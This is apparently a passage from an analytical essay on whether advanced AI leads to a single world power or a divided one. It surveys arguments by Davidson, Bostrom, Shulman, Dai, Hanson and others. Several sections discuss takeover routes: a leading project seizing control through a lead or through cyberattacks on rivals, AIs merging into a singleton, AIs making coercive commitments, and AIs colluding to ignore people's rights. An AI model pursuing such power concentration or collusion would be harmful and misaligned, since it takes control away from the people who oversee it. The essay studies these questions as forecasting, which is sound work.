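Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a slower, peaceful route to dominance. Today's economies grow roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. But if AGI lets countries turn output into more labor, and labor into more output, larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones. The article uses the equation

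Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. A country that starts twice as large as its rival is three times as large once its own output has doubled, and eleven times as large once its output has grown tenfold.

Trade makes this harder because the rest of the world can pool its resources, so the leading country or its trading bloc would need more than half of world output. The spread of technology is the bigger obstacle, since AI companies would earn most by selling their services to factories and workers abroad, and much of the new technology would end up in other countries. Tom Davidson, who wrote the article, tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks a single company is less likely to manage this than a country,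 though he doesn't dismiss the possibility.

Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He argued that if a country with superintelligence advances 100 times faster than normal, human engineers elsewhere will still need months to take its products apart and learn how to make them, and by then the products will be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying a product is easier than inventing it. Kokotajlo answered that during an intelligence explosion, AI that is six months old may be hopelessly outclassed.

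Davidson accepted that such a gap could be enormous, perhaps equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster. The remaining dispute was about what happens when AI software stops improving so quickly. If building the new factories and robots then takes years, followers will have time to get equally good AI and catch up, but they may not if the leader can double its physical capital every few months. Nobody has good evidence about this, so two people who agreed on much of the mechanism could still expect different results.

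### Rivals who strike first

Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Yet the more convincing the case for a decisive advantage, the more reason they have to do so. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, claims that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this claim for the sake of argument and shows that, if true, it makes a race extremely dangerous.

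Nuclear powers are safe from conquest because they can retaliate. Superintelligence would only be decisive if it could take that ability away, so a nuclear-armed rival would see a foreign project as a threat to its existence. The rival might attack data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or small nuclear weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. It could also steal the AI. If rivals can spy on the project, they can keep up with it, but shutting them out may lead them to attack.

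Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons why rivals might hold back. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. They might not know about the project, but it would need so much electricity, equipment and staff that it is unlikely to stay secret. Or they might expect to win themselves, but that requires a very close race, in which nobody has time to be careful.

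They also think a gradual takeoff is unlikely to produce a decisive advantage, since rivals would anticipate the result and new technology would spread across borders in the meantime. This is a serious problem for the slower routes, including Davidson's. A sudden takeoff gives rivals less time, but if they expect one, they may attack before it happens.

Katzke and Futerman argue that states would do better not to race. In their model, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that is certain its rival will race should race too, but it does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back. Imperfect inspections might provide that much trust. But this result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. A government that was confident it could control superintelligence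 might value racing alone at 12, and would then race whatever its rival did. Whether rivals hold back therefore depends partly on how dangerous they believe superintelligence is to the state that builds it.

Rivals may also misjudge when to act. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody is sure how close anyone is and miscalculation is more likely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment. A rival could therefore start a war over a project that would have failed anyway, or wait too long to stop one that would succeed.

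*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* (2026) treats the question as a race between the leader's growth and its opponents' ability to organize. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all won quickly at first, then slowed and gave their enemies time to unite. A leader in AI reaches "escape velocity" if its power becomes self-sustaining before others recognize the threat, agree on a response and carry it out. A transition to superintelligence that takes ten years is therefore much less likely to leave one power in charge than a rapid one. Even a successful attack on the leader would end only that project's bid for control, since one of the attackers might get ahead next.

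## The view that AI removes the limits on the size of political units

Even if nobody ever gets a decisive lead, AI might bring about a singleton by making large political units easier to run. On this view, states and firms stop growing when the problems of controlling them outweigh the benefits of size, and AI will reduce those problems. Forecasters who argue this way use history to identify what has limited the size of political units, then ask how AI would change those limits, so they don't need to extrapolate the past trend.

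Bostrom takes this approach in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, where he asks how a singleton could form if several powers remained after the arrival of machine intelligence. He first notes that a singleton would continue an apparent trend toward "larger scales of political integration". The word "apparent" leaves open how to measure the trend, and his later arguments don't depend on it. One route he considers is a second transition, in which a late breakthrough turns a lead of a few days into a decisive one. He also says that the size of firms and nations depends on technology, military power, finance and culture, and that machine intelligence would change many of these conditions at once.

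### Why states stop growing

Economists explain the limits on a state's size as a trade-off between economies of scale and disagreement among citizens, as described in *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012). Governments supply public goods such as courts, defense and disease control. One citizen's use of these goods leaves just as much for everyone else, and much of their cost is fixed, so the cost per taxpayer falls as the population grows. On these grounds alone, a single world government would be the most efficient arrangement. But everyone in a state has to live under the same laws and foreign policy, and a state that expands usually takes in people who want different ones. It also becomes harder to administer.

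A much simplified formula, which is not Spolaore's own, shows how the two sides balance:

cost per person = F/N + hN,

where N is the population, F is the fixed cost of government, and h is how quickly the costs of disagreement and control rise with size. The cheapest size is N = √(F/h). If AI cut h to a quarter of its present value, the best size for a state would double.

The United Nations has 193 members, so merging them all into a world state would multiply the average size by 193. In the formula, h would have to fall by a factor of 193², or about 37,000. Other formulas would give other numbers, but a moderate fall in the cost of control seems more likely to make states somewhat larger than to merge them all into one. The limit disappears only if h falls nearly to zero.

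AI could also reduce F by making courts, armies and tax offices much cheaper to run, which would give small states less reason to join large ones. If F and h fell in the same proportion, the best size wouldn't change. Trade also reduces the advantage of size. In Alesina and Spolaore's *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the number of countries rises as the world economy becomes more integrated, because a country that can sell everywhere doesn't need a large home market.

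Their model also implies that democratization leads to secessions. Disagreement limits the size of a state only if the people who disagree can impose consequences on their government. A ruler who isn't accountable to them can hold together a larger state than they would choose to live in. AI could therefore enlarge states by helping governments satisfy people who want different things, or by making it safer to ignore them. Loyal officials and soldiers, one of the mechanisms Bostrom discusses, would mainly help rulers ignore them.

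### Whether uncertainty favors a singleton

Bostrom admits that unless we examine the changes in detail, we can't rule out that machine intelligence would break states up instead of uniting them. But he argues that the extra uncertainty may be a reason to think a singleton more likely, because a revolution in machine intelligence might make possible political realignments that had seemed impossible.

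Whether this is right depends on how likely a singleton seemed beforehand. Suppose our expectations about the level of political integration at some future date follow a normal curve, and a singleton exists if integration is above a certain threshold. Greater uncertainty then moves the probability of a singleton toward one half. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the expected level, the chance of a singleton is 2.3 percent, and doubling the standard deviation raises it to 15.9 percent. But if the chance was already 69 percent, the threshold was half a standard deviation below the expected level, and doubling the standard deviation lowers the chance to about 60 percent.

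This is awkward for Bostrom, who had earlier called the singleton hypothesis "more likely true than not". If he still thought so, more uncertainty should have made him less confident in it. He could reply that chapter 11 concerns only a world that is still divided after the transition, where a singleton might be unlikely. The argument would then be consistent, but it would support only a claim about that kind of world.

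He has a better defense if a singleton would be permanent, because the world then has to cross the threshold only once. Suppose integration drifts up and down at random, with no trend. The chance that it has crossed the threshold by a given date is then twice the chance that it is above the threshold on that date. In this case, more turbulence makes a singleton more likely whatever the starting point. If the swings become twice as large, a 4.6 percent chance of crossing rises to 31.7 percent, and a 69 percent chance rises to about 84 percent.

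But a divided world might become permanent too, as in Keeley's objection to Wendt. If both outcomes are permanent, larger random swings only make the world reach one of them sooner. If permanent division is twice as far away as a singleton, the chance of reaching a singleton first is two in three, however large the swings are. So uncertainty alone gives little support for forecasting a singleton, and the forecast has to rest on reasons to expect AI to push toward larger units.

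### Superorganisms

One such reason is loyalty. A whole brain emulation would be software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has built one, but its owner could copy it like any other file. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) argues that competition would favor groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

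Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for an hour's work, delete the copy and start a fresh one. It could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the ones that did best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist this, but Shulman thinks enough people might accept it. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned toward, the view that a person survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

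Even a small advantage could let one lineage of emulations take over the market. Since owners could copy emulations freely, they would keep adding workers until an emulation earned only what its hardware cost to rent. Suppose an hour of computing costs 100 and an ordinary emulation produces 100 in an hour. A lineage that produces 110 can bid the price up to 105, and ordinary emulations then cost more to run than they earn. A government could forbid these practices, but if economies were doubling every few weeks, it might soon fall behind one that allowed them.

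A state could test one emulation exhaustively, save it, and use billions of copies as its soldiers, police and officials, replacing each copy before its opinions had time to change. It could assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman says that a state could use this power to ban weapons of mass destruction or to protect a liberal constitution, but also to create a permanent totalitarian regime. A ruler with such a staff would no longer have to worry about a distant governor rebelling or the army refusing an order.

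In Bostrom's more general version of the argument, the members of a superorganism don't have to be copies of one person, or even emulations, as long as they are all fully committed to the same goal. The argument therefore doesn't depend on brain emulation arriving before other forms of advanced AI. Creating a superorganism would require only a partial solution to what he calls the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its makers intend. The makers would have to be able to give many agents the same goal, even if they couldn't freely choose what that goal was.

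In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson replies that both evolution and human organizations produce much more sharing of values on small scales than on large ones. The parts of a brain share more than the members of a species do, and a team shares more than a nation. He takes this to suggest that shared values are hard to maintain when different parts of a system have to adapt to different conditions. He adds that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains Shulman describes. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to stop running when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson thinks Shulman has shown at most that organizations would become somewhat larger.

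Animals could never be restored to a saved state, so the evolutionary record may not be a good guide to emulations. But Hanson also objects to saved states because copies that always start afresh don't accumulate experience, while copies that adapt to different jobs grow apart, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned. Bostrom suggests training copies of one versatile person for different professions. This would help with skills, but it would also give the copies different experiences, so their values might diverge.

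Resetting would harm some kinds of work more than others. Research depends on learning things nobody knew before, so constant resetting would seriously hinder it. Guarding a building or checking permits requires much less new learning, and an employer may want every guard to behave alike. Superorganisms might therefore be better at holding a large state together than at making it rich.

### Larger firms and larger states

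Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI since the 1990s, expects AGI to have similar effects without any emulations. In a human company, coordination costs grow faster than the number of people and eventually cancel the gains from size. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that a company whose workers were all AGIs loyal to its chief executive would avoid nearly all the costs of people wanting different things. Managers would not need to audit their staff, and departments would have no reason to hide information from each other. Two monopolies that merged could also charge each other efficient prices, which separate monopolies usually don't.

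*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* considers the extreme case, in which copies of one AGI control the whole economy. This might be the best arrangement if output were all that mattered. Some countries might anticipate this, nationalize everything, and put it under an AGI loyal to a leader or a small group. They could then outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised several objections in the comments. One was that loyal AGIs might have the same trouble he had at large companies, where his aims did not conflict with the company's but its plan was too big and complicated for him to understand easily. Dai answered that the divisions could run almost like separate companies, with a chief executive who intervened only when coordination was especially valuable. Shah came to agree that disloyalty was probably the larger problem.

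They made less progress on politics. Shah thought laws against monopoly would restrain companies, and that democratic governments might refuse to centralize. He also asked what would remove the less efficient countries, since a country doesn't go out of business when its economy lags. Dai replied that countries compete for power and prestige, and that those that fell far behind would have little influence on the long-term future. He recalled that many people in the West had favored central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs. He noted that this is also a reason to be wary of predicting the future from theory.

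Dai's argument better explains why a country might put its economy under one AGI than why there would be only one country. If many governments had AGIs of similar ability, each could centralize its own country, and the world might still contain nearly two hundred states. A singleton would also require one country to have a large lead or the countries to merge.

An economic model gives some idea of when central control pays. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can collect more of this knowledge and also process more of it in one place. They imagine a headquarters and N local managers, each with an asset such as a café. Headquarters can process information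 about only K of the assets. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could achieve without headquarters. If there are 100 cafés, α = 0.2 and headquarters can process 20 cafés, coordination must multiply value by about 6. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

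Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of the Mrs. Fields cookie chain already used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The share of American retail sales and jobs in single-store businesses fell from about half to about a third between 1977 and 2007. These examples involve ordinary information technology, so they support the mechanism more than they support any forecast about AGI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that some decisions will stay local, because signals take time to travel or the law requires a human to decide.

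In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of their chapter, the economist Goldfarb argues that AI could instead lead to decentralization. A café franchise already puts much of its local routine in a manual. The knowledge that is hard to write down is often at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply. If AI gave café owners that knowledge, they might not need the franchise. Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly, and notes that 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

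The same could be true of states. A region that stays in a large country partly because it lacks the expertise to manage its own currency or defense might find independence easier with good AI. But AI wouldn't help the region much if the central government was determined to keep it and had an army of perfectly loyal machines.

### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) had suggested a more radical route eleven years earlier. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which creates a larger organization whose staff have their own aims. Dai points out that AIs might be able to merge without that last problem. They could build a new AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals, check its design, and hand over everything they owned to it. He concludes that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into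 a singleton.

Some minds might be unable to merge in this way but able to rewrite their own goals. Dai thinks they could agree to adopt a common goal and have a trusted third party verify that everyone had done so. This process might stop just short of a singleton, because once only two groups were left, no third party would remain to verify the change.

Choosing the weights could be harder than checking the design. Suppose a unit of resources adds 3 points to AI A's goal or 1 point to AI B's. With equal weights, the merged AI would spend everything on A's goal, so B would have no reason to agree to the merger. If B's goal gets slightly more than three-quarters of the weight, the merged AI would spend everything on B's goal instead. Diminishing returns would make this change less abrupt, and the two AIs could agree to divide the resources directly. But they would still have to bargain over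 the shares, much as they would in a trade.

The proposal also assumes that an AI's goals can be identified and averaged. If its goals are spread through a neural network and entangled with everything else it has learned, building a faithful successor may be very difficult. And if the AIs belong to rival governments and obey them, they can't hand over their assets without permission, so a merger would amount to a treaty between those governments.

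Biology provides a rough precedent. Cells that once lived independently now make up bodies, in which most cells no longer reproduce for themselves. Biologists call this kind of change a transition in individuality. AIs might go through another one, since they could copy, edit and combine parts of their minds, and communicate far faster than people do.

Yet billions of years of competition have not produced one organism that displaced all the rest. Success changes the conditions that made it possible. A predator that multiplies runs short of prey, and the surviving prey evolve better defenses. Intelligence could be an exception if a sufficiently intelligent agent can do everything its rivals can and more, as humans have outcompeted stronger and faster animals. But copying a rival's methods doesn't by itself give an agent the rival's territory, allies or legal authority. Better communication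 also makes trade between separate political units cheaper, so it doesn't automatically favor merging them.

### Unification by treaty

Governments or AIs that stayed separate could still create a common authority by agreement. Bostrom expects the gains from cooperation to be large after the transition, because the parties could avoid wars, develop further AI more cautiously, and settle space at a sensible pace. Those with limited ambitions would also prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a fight in which they might lose everything. But he says the prospect of gains isn't enough to produce an agreement, since countries would gain from dealing with overfishing and air pollution and still haven't done so.

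Part of the difficulty is monitoring. Suppose a state gains 30 if it cheats on a treaty undetected and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. The state gains on average by cheating unless inspectors catch it at least 75 percent of the time. AI could make inspectors much better, but it could also help states cheat. Bostrom points out that digital minds designing a weapon might leave hardly any physical trace.

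Reliable lie detection would help, since inspectors could ask officials whether they knew of any violation. But a leader could pass the test by ordering subordinates to cheat in secret and then erasing her own memory of the order. Regularly testing whether officials *intend* to cheat might prevent this, but only if the testing begins before anyone has made such arrangements.

Inspectors might also steal secrets. To prevent this, Shulman proposes joint teams of emulations, with members from every party to the treaty. They could inspect everything but send only short, public messages, and the parties would regularly return them to a saved state so that they couldn't carry secrets home. He thinks scaling up this arrangement could turn many superorganisms into a singleton. However, the parties would have to trust the computers running the inspectors, including those on a rival's territory. Shulman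 suggests open-source software and shared sensors to guard against tampering, but the parties would still have to trust the hardware.

Detection isn't enough if a violation would make the cheater too powerful for punishment to matter. The parties would then need Bostrom's treaty-enforcing agency, in effect a singleton, and they would have to trust it. Stalin did not trust the agency proposed in the Baruch plan. Bostrom hopes AI could make such an agency more trustworthy, because all the parties could oversee its design and check its goals. This is an advantage over a council of human delegates, but it helps only once the parties have agreed on what those goals should be.

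Bargaining can still fail. If two people can make a dollar together but each insists on sixty cents, they make nothing. Some AIs might be able to commit themselves irrevocably and prove it. Such an AI could commit to rejecting any deal that gives it less than 99 percent of the gains, leaving its partner to choose between 1 percent and nothing. The partner could protect itself by committing first to refuse unfair offers. But if both have already made incompatible commitments, they may fail to agree or go to war.

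Bostrom sees no clear reason why such maneuvers would delay an agreement for long if the parties were ever going to reach one. But a fast-growing power may prefer to wait if it could get 40 percent of the gains today and expects to be able to demand 60 percent next year. Its rivals would then want to settle at once or attack before the balance shifts. Rapid progress in AI would make such shifts more common, so AI could make a treaty harder to conclude even while making it easier to verify.

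## The view that power will stay divided

In a multipolar outcome, a handful of AI powers might keep one another in check, as nuclear states do now, or huge numbers of AI systems might compete and trade under common laws, as people and companies do. People who expect either outcome generally think that no project will get far enough ahead to subdue the rest, and that the others would combine against any project that tried. Some also think we should work to keep power divided, whether or not it would stay divided on its own.

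Robin Hanson, who doubted that shared values could hold large superorganisms together, bases much of his case on history, as Bostrom does, but on the history of economic growth rather than of political units.

### Hanson's history of growth

Hanson bases a forecast on the growth estimates that Bostrom used only as an illustration. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he treats the shift to farming, which sped up growth about 250-fold, and the shift to industry, which sped it up about 60-fold, as precedents for what machine intelligence could do.

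To judge who would own the new wealth, Hanson compares how unequal the earlier transitions left the competitors. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), which collects his 2008 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he observes that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry had much less extreme results. Hanson thinks this is mainly because information had started to leak. A hunter could watch farmers plant seeds, and a manufacturer could buy a rival's machine and take it apart. Shared standards made it easier for them to use what they learned.

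Hanson lists more than a dozen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap grows if winning once makes it easier to win again, if the first to arrive can seize something valuable and defend it easily, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors need each other's products, own shares in each other, or can each fill a different niche. Some of these factors favor a wide gap in AI and others a narrow one. A good AI can help build the next one, but AI companies also hire each other's staff and often depend on the same suppliers.

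Hanson imagines a company whose tools are unusually good at improving one another to show what a sudden takeover would require. The company keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knows is the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse seen in public. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century long before nearly everyone else, and his team used its tools to make better tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

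Hanson concludes that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A project that kept its AI secret would lose this help. But an advanced AI could run as millions of copies, which might do the community's work in secret. Engelbart's team had better tools but no extra researchers, so its failure is weaker evidence about an AI project that could create its own.

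Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was more than 10 percent. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind. He would also take seriously any evidence that human brains differ in important ways in design from those of other primates, since a few crucial changes might then have given us our advantage.

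### Why the same past gives opposite forecasts

Hanson has answered a version of the trend argument made by the physicist Max Tegmark. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark writes that people have coordinated over ever larger distances because better transport makes coordination more valuable and better communication makes it easier. He expects this to continue, with new levels of organization above the present ones. Hanson replies in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* that a slow trend toward coordination "hardly implies that one AI will quickly arise and take over the world". *Life 3.0* opens with a story in which an AI redesigns itself four times in five hours and its makers control the world some months later. Hanson notes that humans took roughly a million years to take over after they learned to talk, reason and copy one another, and that teams developing a technology have usually had only modest leads.

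Tegmark and Hanson use different reference classes, the sets of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the future one. Tegmark looks at stages of political organization, across which the number of independent units seems to fall and can go no lower than one. Hanson's cases are growth transitions, and he compares whoever starts each transition with everyone else. The gap between them was enormous for early life and much smaller for farming and industry, so a forecaster using these cases would expect it to be modest for AI.

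Both patterns could be real, because states can merge slowly while every important invention spreads. Hanson's history therefore counts against the first-project claim but hardly affects the singleton hypothesis. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* reports that Hanson has himself suggested a route to a singleton, in which separate national elites may merge into one global elite, which could in time become a kind of world government.

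Hanson's conclusion also depends on whether the competitors are companies or countries, because the industrial precedent is much less reassuring about countries. No manufacturer used the steam engine to take over the world, but industrial countries used their new power to conquer a large part of it. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and from political marginality to a leading position. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95 percent. If the country grew relative to the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, it would reach about 76 percent, still three times as much as everyone else combined. But several countries might speed up at nearly the same time, in which case the balance between them would hardly change.

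Yudkowsky thinks farming and industry are the wrong comparisons for self-improving AI. He compares it only with the first molecule that copied itself, which had no outside partners to share its improvements with. He argues that nobody could have predicted the molecule's effects by extending earlier trends, but someone might have by working out what copying with errors leads to. Hanson answers that no comparison is deep or shallow in itself, because which features matter depends on the purpose. A hammer's color and texture matter for hanging it on a wall, for example, while its weight matters for carrying it. He thinks studies of innovation and growth show which features matter here.

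*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a similar objection to Hanson, using the example of a 100-megaton bomb. It argues that an explosion could wreck the world economy in minutes, far faster than any past economic transition, but that this is irrelevant to whether the bomb would work. Holtz, in a comment on LessWrong, objects that two transitions are too few to establish a series. Ege Erdil replies that forecasters need some model, and that assuming growth will continue at its present rate is no safer.

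Hanson himself gives a one-quarter to one-half chance that the series of transitions won't continue roughly as it has. He and Yudkowsky agreed that long-term trends are only weak evidence about the future. The remaining dispute is mostly about how AI would improve and how easily others could copy it.

### What one project would need to pull away

To pull far ahead, a project has to double its capability in much less time than its lead lasts. If training a new model takes three to six months, a project that is two months ahead can't train a successor in those two months. It might increase its capability faster by improving the software around the model, or by building an AI that learns continuously without a new training run.

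It also matters how much each improvement helps with the next. A simple model is

dC/dt = kCᵖ,

where C is capability, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly greater capability speeds up further progress. If p is 1, the leader's relative advantage stays the same, and if p is more than 1, it widens, as in Davidson's model of national economies. If p is less than 1, the rival gradually catches up in relative terms.

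Suppose p is one-half and both projects start from almost nothing, with the leader starting four months earlier. Capability then grows with the square of time. When the rival has been improving for four months and the leader for eight, the leader is four times as capable. When the rival has been improving for two years, the leader is still four months ahead but only about 1.4 times as capable.

People who expect power to stay divided usually expect diminishing returns from AI development. AI has improved quickly, but the chips, money and researchers used to develop it have also increased quickly, and new power stations and chip factories take years to build. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues that the case for AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on implausible assumptions about growth. If he is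 right, a runaway lead is unlikely. But even with diminishing returns, a project could win if it gained enough in the first few months to act before its rivals caught up.

The project would then have to turn intelligence into power, which may take longer than its lead lasts. Elections happen only every few years, and even a very profitable company would need time to earn enough to buy up the world's computer chips. A cyberattack that sabotaged rivals' training runs would be much faster. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. If it helps defenders, good computer security everywhere would stop a dangerous AI from seizing control but would also stop a well-behaved AI from shutting it down, so both might survive.

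### How long leads last now

Leads in AI have been short in recent years. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes at the top of its capabilities index from February 2024 through June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind.

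The length of a stay at the top roughly measures the leader's advantage in time, because it is how long the leader went before a better model appeared. It doesn't measure how much better the leader was, or show whether the difference would have mattered in a war. Still, one would expect different figures if someone were already steadily extending their lead.

Short leads could matter more if AI progress sped up. By the formula for leads given earlier, a project with a seven-week lead is about 1.3 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and 128 times as capable if it doubles every week.

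But a lead of seven weeks today would probably shrink as all projects sped up. Kokotajlo corrected his own argument for the same reason. If all projects went from doubling their capabilities every four months to doubling them every week, the lead would fall to about three days, and the leader would still be only 1.3 times as capable as the project behind it.

The lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. Suppose a company that is seven weeks ahead doubles its pace while its rivals' pace stays the same. After a year it has made two years' progress and is nearly fourteen months ahead, measured at its rivals' pace. It is therefore more useful to know how much AI speeds up the companies that build it than which company is ahead this month.

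So far the effect seems limited. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), a document describing the model's abilities and risks, the AI company Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) judged that the feedback loops in which AI helps to improve AI had so far been too weak for runaway progress but were getting stronger. These findings are evidence against an intelligence explosion already under way, but not against one in the next few years. Even without doubling its pace, a company could gain on its rivals. If it worked at one and a half times the old pace while they stayed at the old pace, it would add six months to its lead every year.

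The leader may also be further ahead than public models suggest, because companies can use a model privately before they release it. Public models understate the lead only if the leader waits longer than its rivals. If every company waits three months, the public ranking is out of date but the gaps between companies are about right. If the leader waits six months and its closest rival waits one, the real lead is five months longer than it looks. A project that hoped to take over the world would have a good reason to wait, so public rankings would be a poor guide to how far ahead it was.

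### Whether the others could hold a leader back

Even a project that kept extending its lead might have to face all the others at once. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a larger empire can support more cities and research, which help it conquer more land. An early lead therefore usually wins against the computer, but it often fails against other people because they can see what will happen and form an alliance in time.

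Suppose five AI powers have 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15 percent of the world's military strength. The strongest could defeat any one of the others but would lose to the other four combined. If growth slowed before any of them had more than half, the balance might last a very long time.

However, the strongest power can make alliances too. By promising the two weakest a secure share of the winnings, it could assemble 60 percent and defeat the other two. If the three winners then set up a common authority that none of them could defy, they would create a singleton. A rapid takeoff might also leave the other powers too little time to unite. In the past, rebellious provinces and disloyal generals, as well as enemy alliances, limited large empires. If AI makes officials and soldiers reliably loyal, keeping power divided will depend more on alliances.

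How large an advantage the leader needs depends on the weapons available. Assadi points out that a coalition with only 5 percent of world output might have significant leverage over one with 95 percent if it had nuclear weapons. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence. But if only one nuclear power developed reliable missile defenses, it might be able to conquer the world without becoming any richer.

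Settling space could upset a balance of power that had held on Earth. A power that could stop the others from launching spacecraft, but couldn't conquer them, might eventually claim almost everything beyond Earth. If several powers began settling space before any one could block the others, the enormous distances might protect each from the rest and make the division permanent.

### Keeping power divided on purpose

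Some people want a multipolar outcome because they think a singleton would be too dangerous. If the first AI to become very powerful controls everything, its makers have one chance to get its goals right. If it is only one of many, people can learn from its mistakes and improve the next one, while other AIs help contain it. Countries would also have less reason to attack each other's AI projects if they didn't expect the winner to rule them.

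The members of a divided world would need only rules that let them pursue different aims without force. They wouldn't have to agree on what is ultimately good, a question philosophers have failed to settle in more than two thousand years. The United States Constitution is a partial model, because it gives officials limited powers and lets each branch of government check the others. This slows government, but the framers feared tyranny more than delay. Developers could similarly give each AI only the access it needs for its job and have AIs check one another's work. Cryptography might let inspectors test a company's model without learning the company's secrets.

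Such a system is stable only while each member is small compared with the rest. An AI company with 2 percent of the world's resources depends on the other 98 percent for trade and protection, so it has a strong interest in following the rules. A company with 60 percent might do better by breaking them. The plan can therefore help keep power divided, but it gives no reason to expect that power will be divided in the first place.

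It is also unclear how well humans would do if power stayed divided, because hundreds of independent AIs could hold all of it. Voluntary cooperation has worked well for people, but it has done little for orangutans, who can't take much part in it. Even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain by trading with them, as long as people were less far behind at some tasks than at others. But trade wouldn't guarantee people enough to live on, and the AIs might agree among themselves to ignore people's rights.

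### What competition would do to a divided world

Competition might also push a divided world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, which Assadi calls an evolutionary future. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land could support more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Digital minds might face similar pressure. If those that cared only about work kept outcompeting the rest, they could end up running most of the world.

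Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent this. One is a world government, which could ban practices that were profitable but harmful. He accepts that the highest level of organization has risen over time, both in human history and in the evolution of life, but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. If one did, it might not last. Even a world government that survived for a million years would exist for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life.

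He also warns against looking only at existing powers and institutions. In the year 600, someone wondering who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires and failed to foresee the rise of Islam.

Another condition is strong coordination among many independent powers. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licenses and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. They enforced these rules without help from the state. Countries have similarly coordinated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

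Promises between countries are harder to enforce when the stakes are military. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving that country 60 percent of the disputed land, but the extra land might make it strong enough to take the rest later. Assadi discusses a proposal to have each country deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke the agreement. AIs might make firmer promises than governments can, but he doubts that their inner workings will be transparent enough for us to count on those promises.

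Very strong coordination might also count as a singleton itself, since Bostrom's definition doesn't require a central government.

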